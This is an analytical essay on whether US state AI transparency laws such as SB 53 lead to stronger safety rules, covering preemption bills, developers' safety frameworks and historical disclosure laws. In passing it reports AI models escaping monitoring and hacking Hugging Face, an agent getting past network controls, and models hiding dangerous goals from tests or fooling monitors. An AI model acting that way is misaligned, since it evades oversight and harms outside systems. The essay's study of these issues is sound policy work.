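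Developers' reaction to a national transparency law that let stronger state laws survive would be the best test of what they want. If companies that had praised national transparency rules turned against a bill once it allowed this, they probably cared most about ending state regulation. The test works only if the rest of the bill stays much the same, because otherwise they could be objecting to another change.

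### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

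The accord could well reduce demand for legislation. In experiments by Malhotra and his colleagues, voluntary programmes reduced it most when a whole industry joined, and the accord's signatories include all five companies that the San Francisco Public Press counted as large developers under SB 53. But the substitute for legislation would then be a promise, which the signatories might have made even if no state had passed a transparency law. The accord would count against transparency laws only if those laws had made the promise seem sufficient, for instance because officials argued that state disclosure rules would expose any company that broke it.

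There is little sign so far that the accord has ended the debate over legislation. Newsom published his recommendations for compulsory testing seven weeks after it. The accord might help him, because companies that have promised to hire an external auditor have less to lose from a law that requires one. Signs that the accord was holding back legislation would include vetoes, committee reports and lobbying letters that cite it as a reason not to legislate.

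### From a moratorium to a national minimum

Congress's first serious attempt at preemption, a ten-year moratorium in a budget bill, would have replaced state law with almost nothing. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan then offered more in exchange for preemption, first in a June 2026 draft and then in a July bill. Trahan outlined a third version on her own in November.

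| | June 2026 draft (Great American AI Act) | July 2026 bill (FRONTIER Act) | November 2026 outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Those "specifically regulating" the development of AI models | Those imposing "new substantive obligations" on transparency, outside audits or incident reporting | Those less protective than the federal law |
| Ceiling or floor | Ceiling | Ceiling | Floor |
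| Limit on preemption | Three years | None | Full text unpublished |
| State laws expressly saved | General laws; rules on activities after deployment | General laws; rules for deployers and users; protection of minors; state procurement | Full text unpublished |

None of these versions would make disclosure the most that any US law could require of AI developers. Under the July bill, large developers would need an annual compliance audit. The very largest would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions are good enough for a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The text published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The White House's "minimally burdensome" standard is much closer to the federal copy of SB 53 that Americans for Responsible Innovation warned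 against.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary on the June draft, Bullock (2026) makes the strongest case that a federal law would be a stepping stone. He argues that a federal agency would have expertise and rulemaking powers that no state can match. His example is xAI, which he thinks complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory, general framework. California can't demand a better one, but under the draft the Commerce Department could have set a minimum quality. He adds that even a badly run programme would leave a legal basis for building a stronger one when politicians cared more.

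The bill's definition of an incident supports him. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured. The June draft had no such requirement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and the July bill lists "loss of control" without conditions. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack under that wording. The drafters reused much of SB 53's other language, but they had dropped this requirement weeks before the hack exposed its weakness.

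Bullock still thought the June draft would do more harm than good. It would probably have preempted many laws besides those on frontier AI, such as Texas's AI act and Colorado's replacement, and would have stopped states from responding to new risks in 2027, 2028 and 2029. States pass AI laws far more easily than Congress does, so he feared the country might be stuck indefinitely with rules that were adequate in 2026. He would have accepted "one-to-one" preemption, in which Congress overrides state rules only on the subjects it regulates itself, and the July bill moved a long way towards that.

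SB 53's role in this is harder to determine. The push for preemption is older than the act, so SB 53 didn't cause it. The state laws may have increased what Congress had to offer in return for preemption, since it now had working rules to replace and a text to copy. But by Bullock's account, the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model moved Trahan to support the bill, which fits better with the view that SB 53 had no effect.

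### The clauses that would decide

The most important feature of the federal law is whether it sets a ceiling, which states can't exceed, or a floor, which they can build on. A ceiling would stop California from adopting most of Newsom's recommendations on testing and incident reporting. If Congress then left the federal rules unchanged, that would be strong evidence for the substitute account. A floor would extend the duties nationwide and let states add to them.

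The July bill's ceiling on state laws is unclear. It forbids states to "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new" obligations, but doesn't specify what they must be newer than. If "new" means imposed after the bill's enactment, SB 53 would survive but California couldn't add to it. If it means additional to the federal duties, parts of SB 53 would be pre-empted too. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws, but a court would start from the text.

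The three subjects the bill lists also leave out direct safety rules. On its face, the bill would stop a state from requiring an audit but not from requiring developers to monitor models in training. A court could still strike down a state rule that conflicted with the federal one. Otherwise, the bill could push states to skip verification and set conduct standards, even though it is meant to settle the matter nationally.

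A sunset on preemption would limit how long a federal ceiling could do damage. Under the June draft, states would have regained their powers after three years, which would also have given Congress a deadline for improving its own rules. Even so, 203 state legislators signed a letter against it, and Fiefia told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The July bill is narrower, but its preemption has no expiry date, so it could hold back the states for longer on the subjects it covers. A sunset on the federal duties would instead protect against a ratchet, by making Congress decide whether each duty was still worth having.

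Other provisions of the July bill would work against a ratchet. The official who runs the programme could raise the thresholds that determine which companies it covers, and the summary mentions no power to lower them. A final order suspending a model would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding based on the facts at that time.

What states could still do under a federal ceiling depends on its savings clauses. The July bill would keep generally applicable state laws that don't target AI developers. Bonta's suit against OpenAI rests on laws of that kind, so California could probably still sue after an accident even if it couldn't require a report beforehand. But it would have less of the information it needs to bring a case.

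Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the November outline, which would replace the ceiling with a floor. Someone would then have to decide which state laws are "more protective". Illinois is stricter about timing, giving developers 72 hours to report an incident where the June draft gave them 15 days. But Illinois probably requires death or injury for events that the federal draft would count without either, which would make its rule looser about what to report. A floor applied to each duty separately could keep the shorter deadline and add the wider definition, but one applied to whole statutes might lose one or the other.

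Trahan released the outline sixteen days after Democrats won both chambers, so the election is a more likely cause than anything in a filing. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. She would have to reintroduce the bill in January, since bills expire with each Congress, and then get it past a president who has spent a year attacking state AI laws. The Democrats' majorities are too small to override a veto without Republican votes. If the bill fails and nothing replaces it, the states will keep their laws and can still strengthen them, but there will be no federal agency of the kind Bullock wants.

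## Developers' safety conduct before and after the mandates

If a state passes no further AI law, developers' conduct can help show whether its transparency law was sufficient or a substitute for stronger rules. Disclosure may have been enough if developers have become more careful. The law is more likely to have been a substitute if they file every document while their practice stays the same or gets worse, because the filings make the problem seem dealt with.

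Comparing developers' safety conduct before and after the mandates takes three separate measurements: whether the required documents exist, how specific and binding they are, and what developers do. A company can do well on one and badly on another. For example, xAI committed in its safety framework to share evaluation results, but in 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that usually contains them (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

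### Documents that existed before the law

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks. Twelve did so before SB 53 took effect, including all five that the San Francisco Public Press counted as large developers. Six others that had promised to, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published one when Stelling and colleagues checked. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026), a study of how the frameworks have changed, counted the same twelve publishers in September 2026. The developers SB 53 covers already had frameworks, so the existence of one is weak evidence that the law changed anything.

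Developers did publish a new kind of document, and the dates and wording leave little doubt that the laws were the reason. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, separate from its main safety policy. xAI replaced its Risk Management Framework with a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework on 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it describes as "focused on specific regulatory obligations". The contents page uses both "systemic risk", the European term, and "critical safety incident", the Californian one, so the company seems to have written one document for both jurisdictions.

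Developers may still not be publishing everything SB 53 requires. When a large developer makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. xAI revised its framework on 30 June 2026. Zhu found 44 material changes in the new version, 24 of which weakened, removed or relocated an earlier commitment. One of them replaced a numerical limit on how often a model may be dishonest in a benchmark test with general "risk acceptance criteria". Zhu found no published explanation for any of the changes. The statute doesn't define a material change, xAI may have explained itself somewhere Zhu didn't look, and Zhu doesn't accuse the company of breaking the law. But this duty is among the easiest in the act to check, and an official reading the frameworks would probably have asked xAI about it.

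Anthropic publishes a list of changes to its compliance framework. However, it has withdrawn the three earlier versions from the host website, so readers can't check the list against them.

### How much the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues, from the French nonprofit SaferAI, produced the most detailed assessment of the frameworks' contents. They scored all twelve on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it omitted and 100% for exemplary treatment, and firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Meta got 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%.

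A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores don't just reflect an unreachable standard. The frameworks were weakest at handling unexpected risks, and no company scored above 10% for having a process to discover new kinds of risk.

These scores rate companies' written promises, so they can't measure whether a company keeps them or whether the processes it describes are any good. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The main limitation for judging SB 53 is the age of the policies scored, which include Anthropic's from May 2025 and xAI's from August 2025 but not Anthropic's 2026 policy. The results can therefore serve only as a baseline for measuring the law's effect.

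Two broader indices from 2025 have the same limitation. Wan, Klyman and colleagues published the third edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index that December. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering subjects such as training data, computing power and how people use the models. The average score fell to 40, from 58 the year before. Part of that fall probably reflects new indicators and newly added companies, so it doesn't show that the same firms became that much more secretive.

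The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade companies, also covers research and conduct. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, in both 2025 editions, and no company got more than a D for its plans to keep very capable AI under control. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, so the evidence behind its grades is worth checking.

Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's assessment, while the Future of Life Institute ranked Google DeepMind higher. Stelling and colleagues explain that they gave credit only for the content of a company's framework, and Meta's describes threat scenarios in more detail. The institute also gave credit for published research and test results. Measures like the institute's deserve more weight in judging whether a law changed behaviour.

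### How the texts changed after 1 January 2026

Zhu compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks and recorded whether each commitment stayed the same, became stronger or weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Zhu also checked whether the developer disclosed each change in its own account of the revision. The table gives totals for six revisions published before SB 53 took effect and six published after.

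| | Before 1 January 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments weakened, removed or relocated | 113 | 117 |
| Commitments strengthened | 31 | 45 |
| Commitments added | 52 | 121 |
| Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or relocated them | 78% | 72% |
| Share of all material changes that the developer's account did not fully identify | 60% | 67% |

After the mandates, developers kept weakening their existing commitments at about the same rate as before, but they added more than twice as many new ones. This increase doesn't fit the idea that developers stopped making commitments once those commitments had legal force. However, Meta's April 2026 rewrite accounts for almost half of the additions, and the count gives minor and vital commitments equal weight.

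The small fall in the weakening share also depends heavily on Anthropic. Without that company's revisions, the share drops from 76% to 60%, which looks like a real improvement. There are only a handful of revisions on each side of the comparison, so neither result is good evidence that SB 53 made frameworks better or worse.

The last row of the table matters if officials are to learn from what companies publish. SB 53 requires companies to justify revisions, but they can do so in general terms without listing what changed. Anthropic's account of its February 2026 policy runs to more than 14,000 words, but Zhu judged that it did not fully identify 58 of the 86 material changes. Across all the companies that published an account, readers were less likely to learn about a weakened commitment than a strengthened one. An official who relied on these accounts would think the frameworks were holding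 up better than they were. Zhu recommends requiring developers to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

Anthropic's Claude models did much of the coding of policy changes, and no human other than Zhu checked it independently. The results show no sign of bias towards Anthropic, since 93% of the changes to existing commitments in its 2026 policy weakened them, the highest share for any revision that year. The models' codes matched Zhu's final codes much more closely on the direction of changes than on whether the company had announced them, so the figures on weakening are more reliable than those on announcements.

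### Does a duty to keep promises lead companies to promise less?

SB 53 holds large developers to their own frameworks, so a cautious lawyer would advise them to promise as little as possible. If companies followed that advice, the law would displace voluntary commitments stricter than its requirements. The American Enterprise Institute instead expects that mandated transparency "holds developers to safety commitments".

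Anthropic's February 2026 policy is the most prominent case for the lawyer's theory. Under the previous version, Anthropic would have paused training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's security. In the new version, published eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic promises to delay development as needed only while it believes it has a significant lead over its competitors. It also dropped a promise to delete a model's weights in some circumstances. Anthropic explained that it wanted commitments it could realistically keep on its own, and that other measures needed the whole industry. This explanation is about competition, but a company worried about lawsuits might well give the same one.

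Over a longer period, the timing counts against the legal explanation, because Anthropic and OpenAI both loosened their safety policies before any American state had a frontier transparency law. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause whenever its models outran its safety procedures. In October 2024, almost a year before SB 53 became law, it softened this to acting promptly to reduce the risk, with interim measures allowed. Until April 2025, OpenAI had said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that month, allowed it to consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would even consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar. Zhu found that OpenAI had materially changed 32 existing commitments, and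 had weakened, removed or moved 30 of them.

Anthropic's pledge to pause may never have been enforceable under SB 53. The company probably publishes its separate compliance framework to satisfy the law, because that framework's rules on revision repeat the statute almost word for word. If so, the duty to follow the published framework didn't apply to the pause pledge, and dropping the pledge did little to reduce Anthropic's legal risk. The fines are also small, at most $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that the duty covers, though the damage to a company's reputation from a finding that it had broken its safety promises could be much greater.

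The clearest sign of a law lowering a developer's promise is a minor change by Microsoft. In February 2026 the company changed the interval for reviewing its framework from every six months to at least every twelve, "to align with regulatory obligations". The new interval matches the minimum in the European Code of Practice, which requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months.

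Separate compliance documents could have a similar but less noticeable effect. Anthropic's earlier policy expected security audits to include independent validation of its threat modelling, sampling of its controls, and tests by renowned outside experts. Zhu found that this commitment survives only in the compliance framework, which says that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". The state can probably enforce only this vaguer wording.

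Observers could test the lawyer's theory by comparing the main and separate frameworks of each company that has both. Legal liability can explain why a company would be vaguer in one than in the other, but competition can't easily explain it because it affects the whole company. OpenAI's separate framework came three months after the Midas Project accused the company of breaking its main one, which fits the theory. But European enforcement was also about to begin, which gave OpenAI another reason to write it.

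### What a complete filing can leave out

SB 53 doesn't specify what information large developers must put in the summaries of internal risks that they send the state. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, make the same complaint about the European Code and propose a list of questions that developers should answer. They include:

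- how long models work without a human steering them;
- what proportion of the changes to the company's training systems a human expert reviews;
- whether the company has tested if its models can fool the systems that monitor them;
- how many employees have access to the models, and which uses it prohibits.

A developer could probably say nothing about any of these and still comply with California's law. Charnock and colleagues recognise that some answers would help competitors or attackers, so they suggest publishing short summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders.

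Some companies already let outsiders look more closely than the law requires. Charnock and colleagues describe how a staff member at the nonprofit evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. An observer who counted only statutory filings would miss this kind of conduct.

The proposed list is aimed at models that do sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research, so it might not have covered the models that attacked Hugging Face, which OpenAI was still testing. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI admitted that the model that escaped was never being monitored. About six weeks before the attack, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, which includes a section on detecting and triaging critical safety incidents.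 This is the closest example in the record of a developer with good safety documents but poor safety practice. It is only one incident at one company, but it happened more than six months after SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI is one of the few developers the law was written for.

Even an honest filing can't prove that a model is safe. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that a model that hides a dangerous goal during testing leaves the same record as a model without one. SB 53 has civil penalties, so they overstate the case when they say it "kept the claims and dropped the teeth" of the vetoed SB 1047, but the law doesn't give any outsider the access needed to check a developer's claims. Improvements in reported test results are therefore weak evidence of better conduct. Measures that cost a company money are stronger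 evidence, because it has less reason to take them for show.

### Why OpenAI held back in 2026

After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it had paused for two weeks some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and had put its largest planned training run on hold. It also made a new form of monitoring, which requires about 20% more computing power, mandatory for its most capable training runs, according to The Next Web. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

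In September it paused more training after an agent got past network controls during a training run. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations' systems, said in August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

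The hack explains the timing of OpenAI's pause better than SB 53 does, so the pause does little to show that disclosure is working without further law. OpenAI announced the pause about five weeks after the hack, when SB 53 had been in force for more than seven months. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company gave two reasons for its new urgency: the hack and early evidence that its Astra model might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework.

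The Critical threshold does leave open the possibility that the law played a part. If the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's framework for the purposes of SB 53, training Astra without the required safeguards could have been illegal as well as dangerous. The European Commission had also gained the power to restrict models 16 days before the announcement. Either law could have strengthened the position of employees who wanted to stop, even if nobody outside the company mentioned it. But companies have also held models back without any such law. In 2019, OpenAI initially withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse.

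Reputation is the hardest explanation to separate from the incident, because the hack both damaged OpenAI's reputation and revealed a danger. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how the company contains models during research and monitors them in internal use. It appeared on 18 November, two days after California sued the company and the same day Newsom published his recommendations, so OpenAI clearly had reason to look careful that week. The pauses are more convincing than the post because they delayed OpenAI's products.

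It would help to know whether OpenAI keeps paying for the extra monitoring after public attention fades, since a company that was protecting its image would be tempted to cut it. The company's internal messages from August would also help, and some could emerge in the state's lawsuit. The law deserves some of the credit for the pause if managers discussed their duties under SB 53 when they decided on it, but probably little if they discussed only how to contain the models.

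For now, the pauses are evidence for the no-effect account of developers' conduct. They also make it harder to interpret what happens in 2027. If developers behave well and legislators lose interest, that may be because the hack frightened the companies, and disclosure may have had little to do with it.

### Comparing developers the law covers with those it doesn't

The best available design is a before-and-after comparison of two groups, which economists call difference-in-differences. A researcher measures how much conduct changed among the developers SB 53 covers, then subtracts the change among developers it doesn't cover:

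estimated effect = change among covered developers − change among uncovered developers

As with the bill counts for states with and without a transparency law, the subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally. It works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law.

Zhu's list of framework versions shows how fragile the result can be. For each year, the table counts the developers that published a revised version of their main framework. The covered group is the five large developers listed by the San Francisco Public Press.

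| | Revised in 2025 | Revised in 2026, by September |
|---|---|---|
| Five covered developers | 4 | 4 |
| Seven other developers | 0 | 2 |

The share of covered developers revising their frameworks didn't change, while the share of other developers doing so rose from zero to 29%. This comparison implies that SB 53 made companies 29 percentage points less likely to update their frameworks, but that estimate isn't credible because the whole effect comes from Microsoft and the Korean company Naver each publishing one revision.

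SaferAI's scores would be a better starting point. The five covered developers averaged 25% and the other seven averaged 15%. If SaferAI scored all of them again in 2027 on the same criteria, and the averages had risen to 33% and 18%, the estimated effect would be eight minus three, or five, percentage points. Measures of conduct would be better still, such as whether a developer published its test results by the day of release, whether outsiders tested the model before release, and how much of its internal training the developer monitored.

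Even with better measures, the developers SB 53 covers would differ from those it doesn't. The law covers developers of the most capable models, which need more safeguards. OpenAI adopted its expensive monitoring as Astra approached the Critical threshold, which perhaps no uncovered developer has reached. In a simple comparison, that change would look like an effect of the law, although it came from the model's abilities. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing what developers do when their models reach the same level of capability, even if they reach it a year apart.

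European rules affect both groups. Amazon and Microsoft, which are not on the list of five, signed the Code of Practice in 2025, while Meta, which is on the list, refused. If Meta's conduct improved as much as that of the other four, the Code would be a less likely explanation for the improvement. But that comparison would rest on a single company, and the AI Act's duties apply to Meta even though it did not sign the Code.

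The "before" period also has to end earlier than December 2025. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and Anthropic and xAI had their new documents ready by December, so a December baseline would already include part of the law's effect.

Because the covered developers already published frameworks voluntarily, the law's main effect may be to stop them from disclosing less later. This effect would be invisible while every developer still wanted to publish. It would become visible if commercial pressure grew and uncovered developers withdrew their frameworks or stopped releasing test results, while covered developers kept publishing both. Researchers should therefore record withdrawals as carefully as improvements.

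Researchers can also compare how open the same company is about different subjects. SB 53 requires disclosure about catastrophic risk but not, for example, about a model's energy use. If a company became more open about catastrophic risk but not about energy, its size and the ability of its models would not explain the difference. The Hugging Face hack could explain it, because the hack drew attention to catastrophic risk and not to energy. The cleanest data would come from January to early July 2026, when SB 53 applied and the hack had not yet happened. Six months is a short time for a company to change its habits, but researchers can still use archived frameworks and model cards to reconstruct what companies disclosed then.

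## How early a verdict could be reached

Six months of data is of limited use for judging companies and even less for judging legislatures, which can take decades to follow a disclosure law with a stricter one. Past intervals between such laws give a rough idea of how long a verdict on SB 53 and its successors may take.

### Earlier disclosure laws

The table covers four subjects on which the US Congress began with disclosure, notification or research.

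| Subject | First federal law | Later, stronger laws | Gaps in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and drugs | 1906 | 1938, 1962 | 32, 24 |
| Air pollution | 1955 | 1963, 1970 | 8, 7 |
| Toxic substances | 1976 | 2016 | 40 |
| Securities | 1933 | No merit review | 93 so far |

The first laws did different things. The 1906 act also banned adulterated food, the 1955 act mainly funded research, and the 1976 act gave regulators some power to restrict chemicals. Which later law counts as the substantive one is also a matter of judgement. Congress didn't require national air-quality standards until 1970, so the wait for a substantive clean-air law was 15 years, or eight if the weaker 1963 act counts.

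In securities, Congress never moved from requiring disclosure to merit review, which lets an official block a sale because its terms are unfair. Federal law lets a company sell a terrible investment if it describes the investment honestly. The 1933 act left states free to use merit review, and some did. In 1996, Congress barred them from applying it to securities listed on the main national exchanges. A federal disclosure law can therefore coexist with stronger state rules for 63 years before Congress stops states from going further.

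The designers of the 1933 act had expected more controls to follow. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2002) reports that President Roosevelt's adviser Felix Frankfurter called it a "modest first installment of legislative controls". Supporters of SB 53 describe their law in much the same way, but their hopes are weak evidence of what will follow.

Disasters shortened some of the waits. A bill to replace the 1906 law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. In 1937, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people. No law required the manufacturer to test it for safety, and officials could seize it only because the word "elixir" on the label falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Congress passed the new act the following year. One can credit the new act to the old law, whose gap had become obvious, or to the disaster. People now face the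 same choice between SB 53 and the Hugging Face hack.

A more recent case comes from the EU, which expanded a disclosure duty and then cut it back. In 2014 it required some large companies to report on environmental and social matters, and in 2022 it extended the duty to roughly 50,000 companies. In 2025 it postponed the duty for most of them and then agreed to exempt the great majority. Some of the exempted companies had been reporting for years, so for them the EU withdrew a duty already in force. But it acted because it was worried about costs and competitiveness, not because the reports had been reassuring. The case is therefore evidence that disclosure duties can shrink, but it doesn't show that legislators learn from them.

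These cases are all in the table because they are famous, and a disclosure law usually becomes famous because something followed it. If Congress had passed 20 other notification laws that led to nothing stronger, few people would remember them, and the table would look the same. The dates therefore show that long waits happen, but not how often a disclosure law leads to anything stronger.

### What larger samples show

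*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) compared 15 American disclosure systems and three international ones on whether each had come to cover more of the problem, produce better information and attract more users. Reporting on corporate finance, mortgage lending and school performance had improved in all three ways, and reporting on nutrition, toxic releases and campaign finance had improved in some. Reporting on labour unions' finances and workplace hazards had barely improved since the laws passed. In general, systems were more likely to weaken than to improve.

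Their explanation is that disclosure burdens a few organisations heavily and benefits many people a little, so the organisations tend to win once the crisis that produced the law has faded. A disclosure system can avoid this if organised groups use the information, or if some of the disclosing organisations come to benefit from it. The union finance law had neither advantage. Congress passed it in 1959, and the first major change came 44 years later, with support from non-union businesses rather than union members.

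Frontier AI seems better placed, and on this theory the state AI laws have a reasonable chance of improving. The Midas Project already compares a developer's conduct with its published promises, and OpenAI and Anthropic backed Illinois's law. But the groups that use the filings are small, and the companies' support may not last.

But a disclosure system can improve for decades and still only require disclosure, as securities law shows. Fung and colleagues also count wider coverage as improvement, whether or not evidence justified it. In 1990, Washington State passed a law on telling residents about released sex offenders in their area. Police or legislators extended the system in seven different years between 1993 and 2005, until even hotels had to warn guests about offenders staying there. The offenders had little political influence. The book treats this as an example of a system that lasts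 and grows, but a ratchet would look much the same.

The 18 cases were handpicked, so the proportions aren't rates. Political scientists have studied larger samples of laws using survival analysis, a method from medicine for working out how long patients live and what affects their chances. They measure the time until a law is amended or repealed instead of the time until a patient dies.

Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that Congress was more likely to amend a major law if it had passed under divided government, or when the House and Senate were ideologically far apart. A report on a follow-up project, reproduced on the grants website Grantome, adds that less divisive and less complex laws last longer.

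If this also holds for states, the AI laws should be fairly stable. Democrats held the governorship and both chambers in California, New York and Illinois when those laws passed, and only five Illinois legislators voted against SB 315. Several years without change in Illinois would therefore be likely whatever effect the law was having, so they would be weaker evidence that the law is a substitute. A federal transparency law passed in 2027 would need a Democratic Congress and a Republican president to agree, so it might be less stable. That slightly weakens the worry that Congress would pass a mild law and never return to it.

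Repeals are rarer. Ragusa and Birkhead's *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* (2015) identified 89 major repeals by Congress from 1877 to 2012, or about two every three years across all federal law. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015), a summary of the research, explains that repeals are most likely when a united party takes power after a long time in the minority. If a party has controlled both chambers for a decade, greater unity makes no difference. Berry, Burden and Howell similarly found that federal programmes were more likely to end when the sitting Congress differed from the one that created them.

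These findings affect how to test for a ratchet. Democrats have controlled both chambers of California's legislature since the 1990s, so a repeal of SB 53 is unlikely for reasons unrelated to bureaucratic growth. If the law survived to 2035, for example, that would be poor evidence that duties can't be withdrawn. The change of party could also explain a repeal soon after Republicans took over, so such a repeal wouldn't be good evidence that anyone had read the filings.

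The best evidence on how long policy choices last comes from referendums. In *How long do policy changes matter?*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff examines more than 800 state policies that narrowly passed or failed since 1900. After a century, just under 80% of those that passed were in place, compared with just under 40% of those that failed. Many of the failed policies passed within a few years or decades, but few more did after that.

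He thinks that results persist because people stop paying attention after the vote, and he found no evidence that policies create their own support over time. This fits poorly with the political chain in the stepping-stone account, which depends on a law winning supporters for stronger rules. He found suggestive evidence that one policy slightly affects the chances of similar policies, but he tracked only versions of the same policy, not the move from disclosure to safety standards. He also found that policies that fail in Congress often pass later in a weaker form, as when California rejected SB 1047 and then passed SB 53.

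None of these researchers estimated how often a disclosure law leads to a conduct standard. Counting amendments wouldn't provide that estimate, because legislatures amend laws constantly. *The Amended Statute* (Cross, 2025) proposes a way of interpreting laws suited to "a republic of amended statutes". An observer has to know what an amendment does before treating it as evidence that a disclosure law is leading to a conduct standard.

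### What years of silence can prove

Without a measured rate, the best option is to assume one. Suppose half of the transparency laws on the stepping-stone path lead to a binding conduct standard within 10 years, half of those on the substitute path do so within 40, and the chance on each path is the same every year. These numbers are invented, and 10 years is optimistic compared with most of the American examples.

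The chance of still having no standard after *t* years is 2^(−*t*/10) on the stepping-stone path and 2^(−*t*/40) on the substitute path. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio for silence:

likelihood ratio for silence = 2^(−3*t*/40)

After three years, the two chances are 0.81 and 0.95, so the ratio is about 0.86.

If a standard does pass, the ratio also depends on the rate at which standards pass on each path. That rate is four times as high on the stepping-stone path, because the median wait is a quarter as long. The ratio for a standard that passes after *t* years is therefore 4 × 2^(−3*t*/40).

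| Years since the transparency law | Ratio if there is still no standard | Ratio if a standard passes at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| 44 | 0.10 | 0.4 |

An observer who began by thinking a transparency law equally likely to be a stepping stone or a substitute would put the chance of a stepping stone at 46% after three years without a standard, which is hardly a change. If a standard passed after one year, that chance would rise to 79%. It would take about 44 years without a standard for the odds to favour a substitute by ten to one. A standard that passed after more than about 27 years would also slightly favour a substitute, since a stepping stone would probably have led to one sooner.

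Observing several places at once shortens the wait for a verdict. If California, New York, Illinois and the EU were independent, 11 years of silence in all four would be as informative as 44 years in one. But they copy each other, and Congress could affect all three states at once, so the wait would be longer than 11 years.

Assuming a constant yearly chance is convenient but probably wrong. In the referendum data, most of the failed policies that eventually passed did so fairly early. If AI laws follow that pattern, we can learn more from the first decade of silence than the table suggests, and less from later decades. Silence might also never settle the question. For example, if 40% of laws on the stepping-stone path and 80% of those on the substitute path never lead to a standard, the ratio can't fall below 0.5, however long the silence lasts.

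Early adoption of a conduct standard is stronger evidence than late adoption, but much weaker if it follows an alarming incident. Suppose California adopted a standard in September 2027, about 1.7 years after SB 53 took effect. By the formula, this would favour the stepping stone by 3.7 to one. But if an event like the Hugging Face hack made the chance of a standard within about a year 50% on the stepping-stone path and 40% on the substitute path, the ratio would be only 1.25.

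The calculation also leaves out the ratchet and no-effect accounts. Under either, a standard could arrive as quickly as under the stepping-stone account, so timing alone can't distinguish the three.

### When something cuts the observation short

California is unlikely to provide 44 undisturbed years of data. Statisticians call an observation censored when it ends before the event they are waiting for has happened or had a full chance to happen. If a patient leaves a five-year trial after two years, researchers know that she survived for two years. They shouldn't record her as having died or as having survived for five.

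The same applies if Congress bars states from passing new rules for AI developers. If it did so in January 2028, California would have gone two years without adopting a conduct standard, which gives a ratio of about 0.90. It would be a mistake to record that SB 53 never led to a conduct standard, because nobody would know what California would have done in 2029.

The usual methods for handling censored data assume that the interruption is unrelated to the outcome. That assumption is doubtful for preemption, because companies push hardest for it, and Congress has most reason to act, when states are about to tighten their rules. Preemption would then remove the cases in which a state was about to adopt a standard, and the remaining record would make states look more passive than they were.

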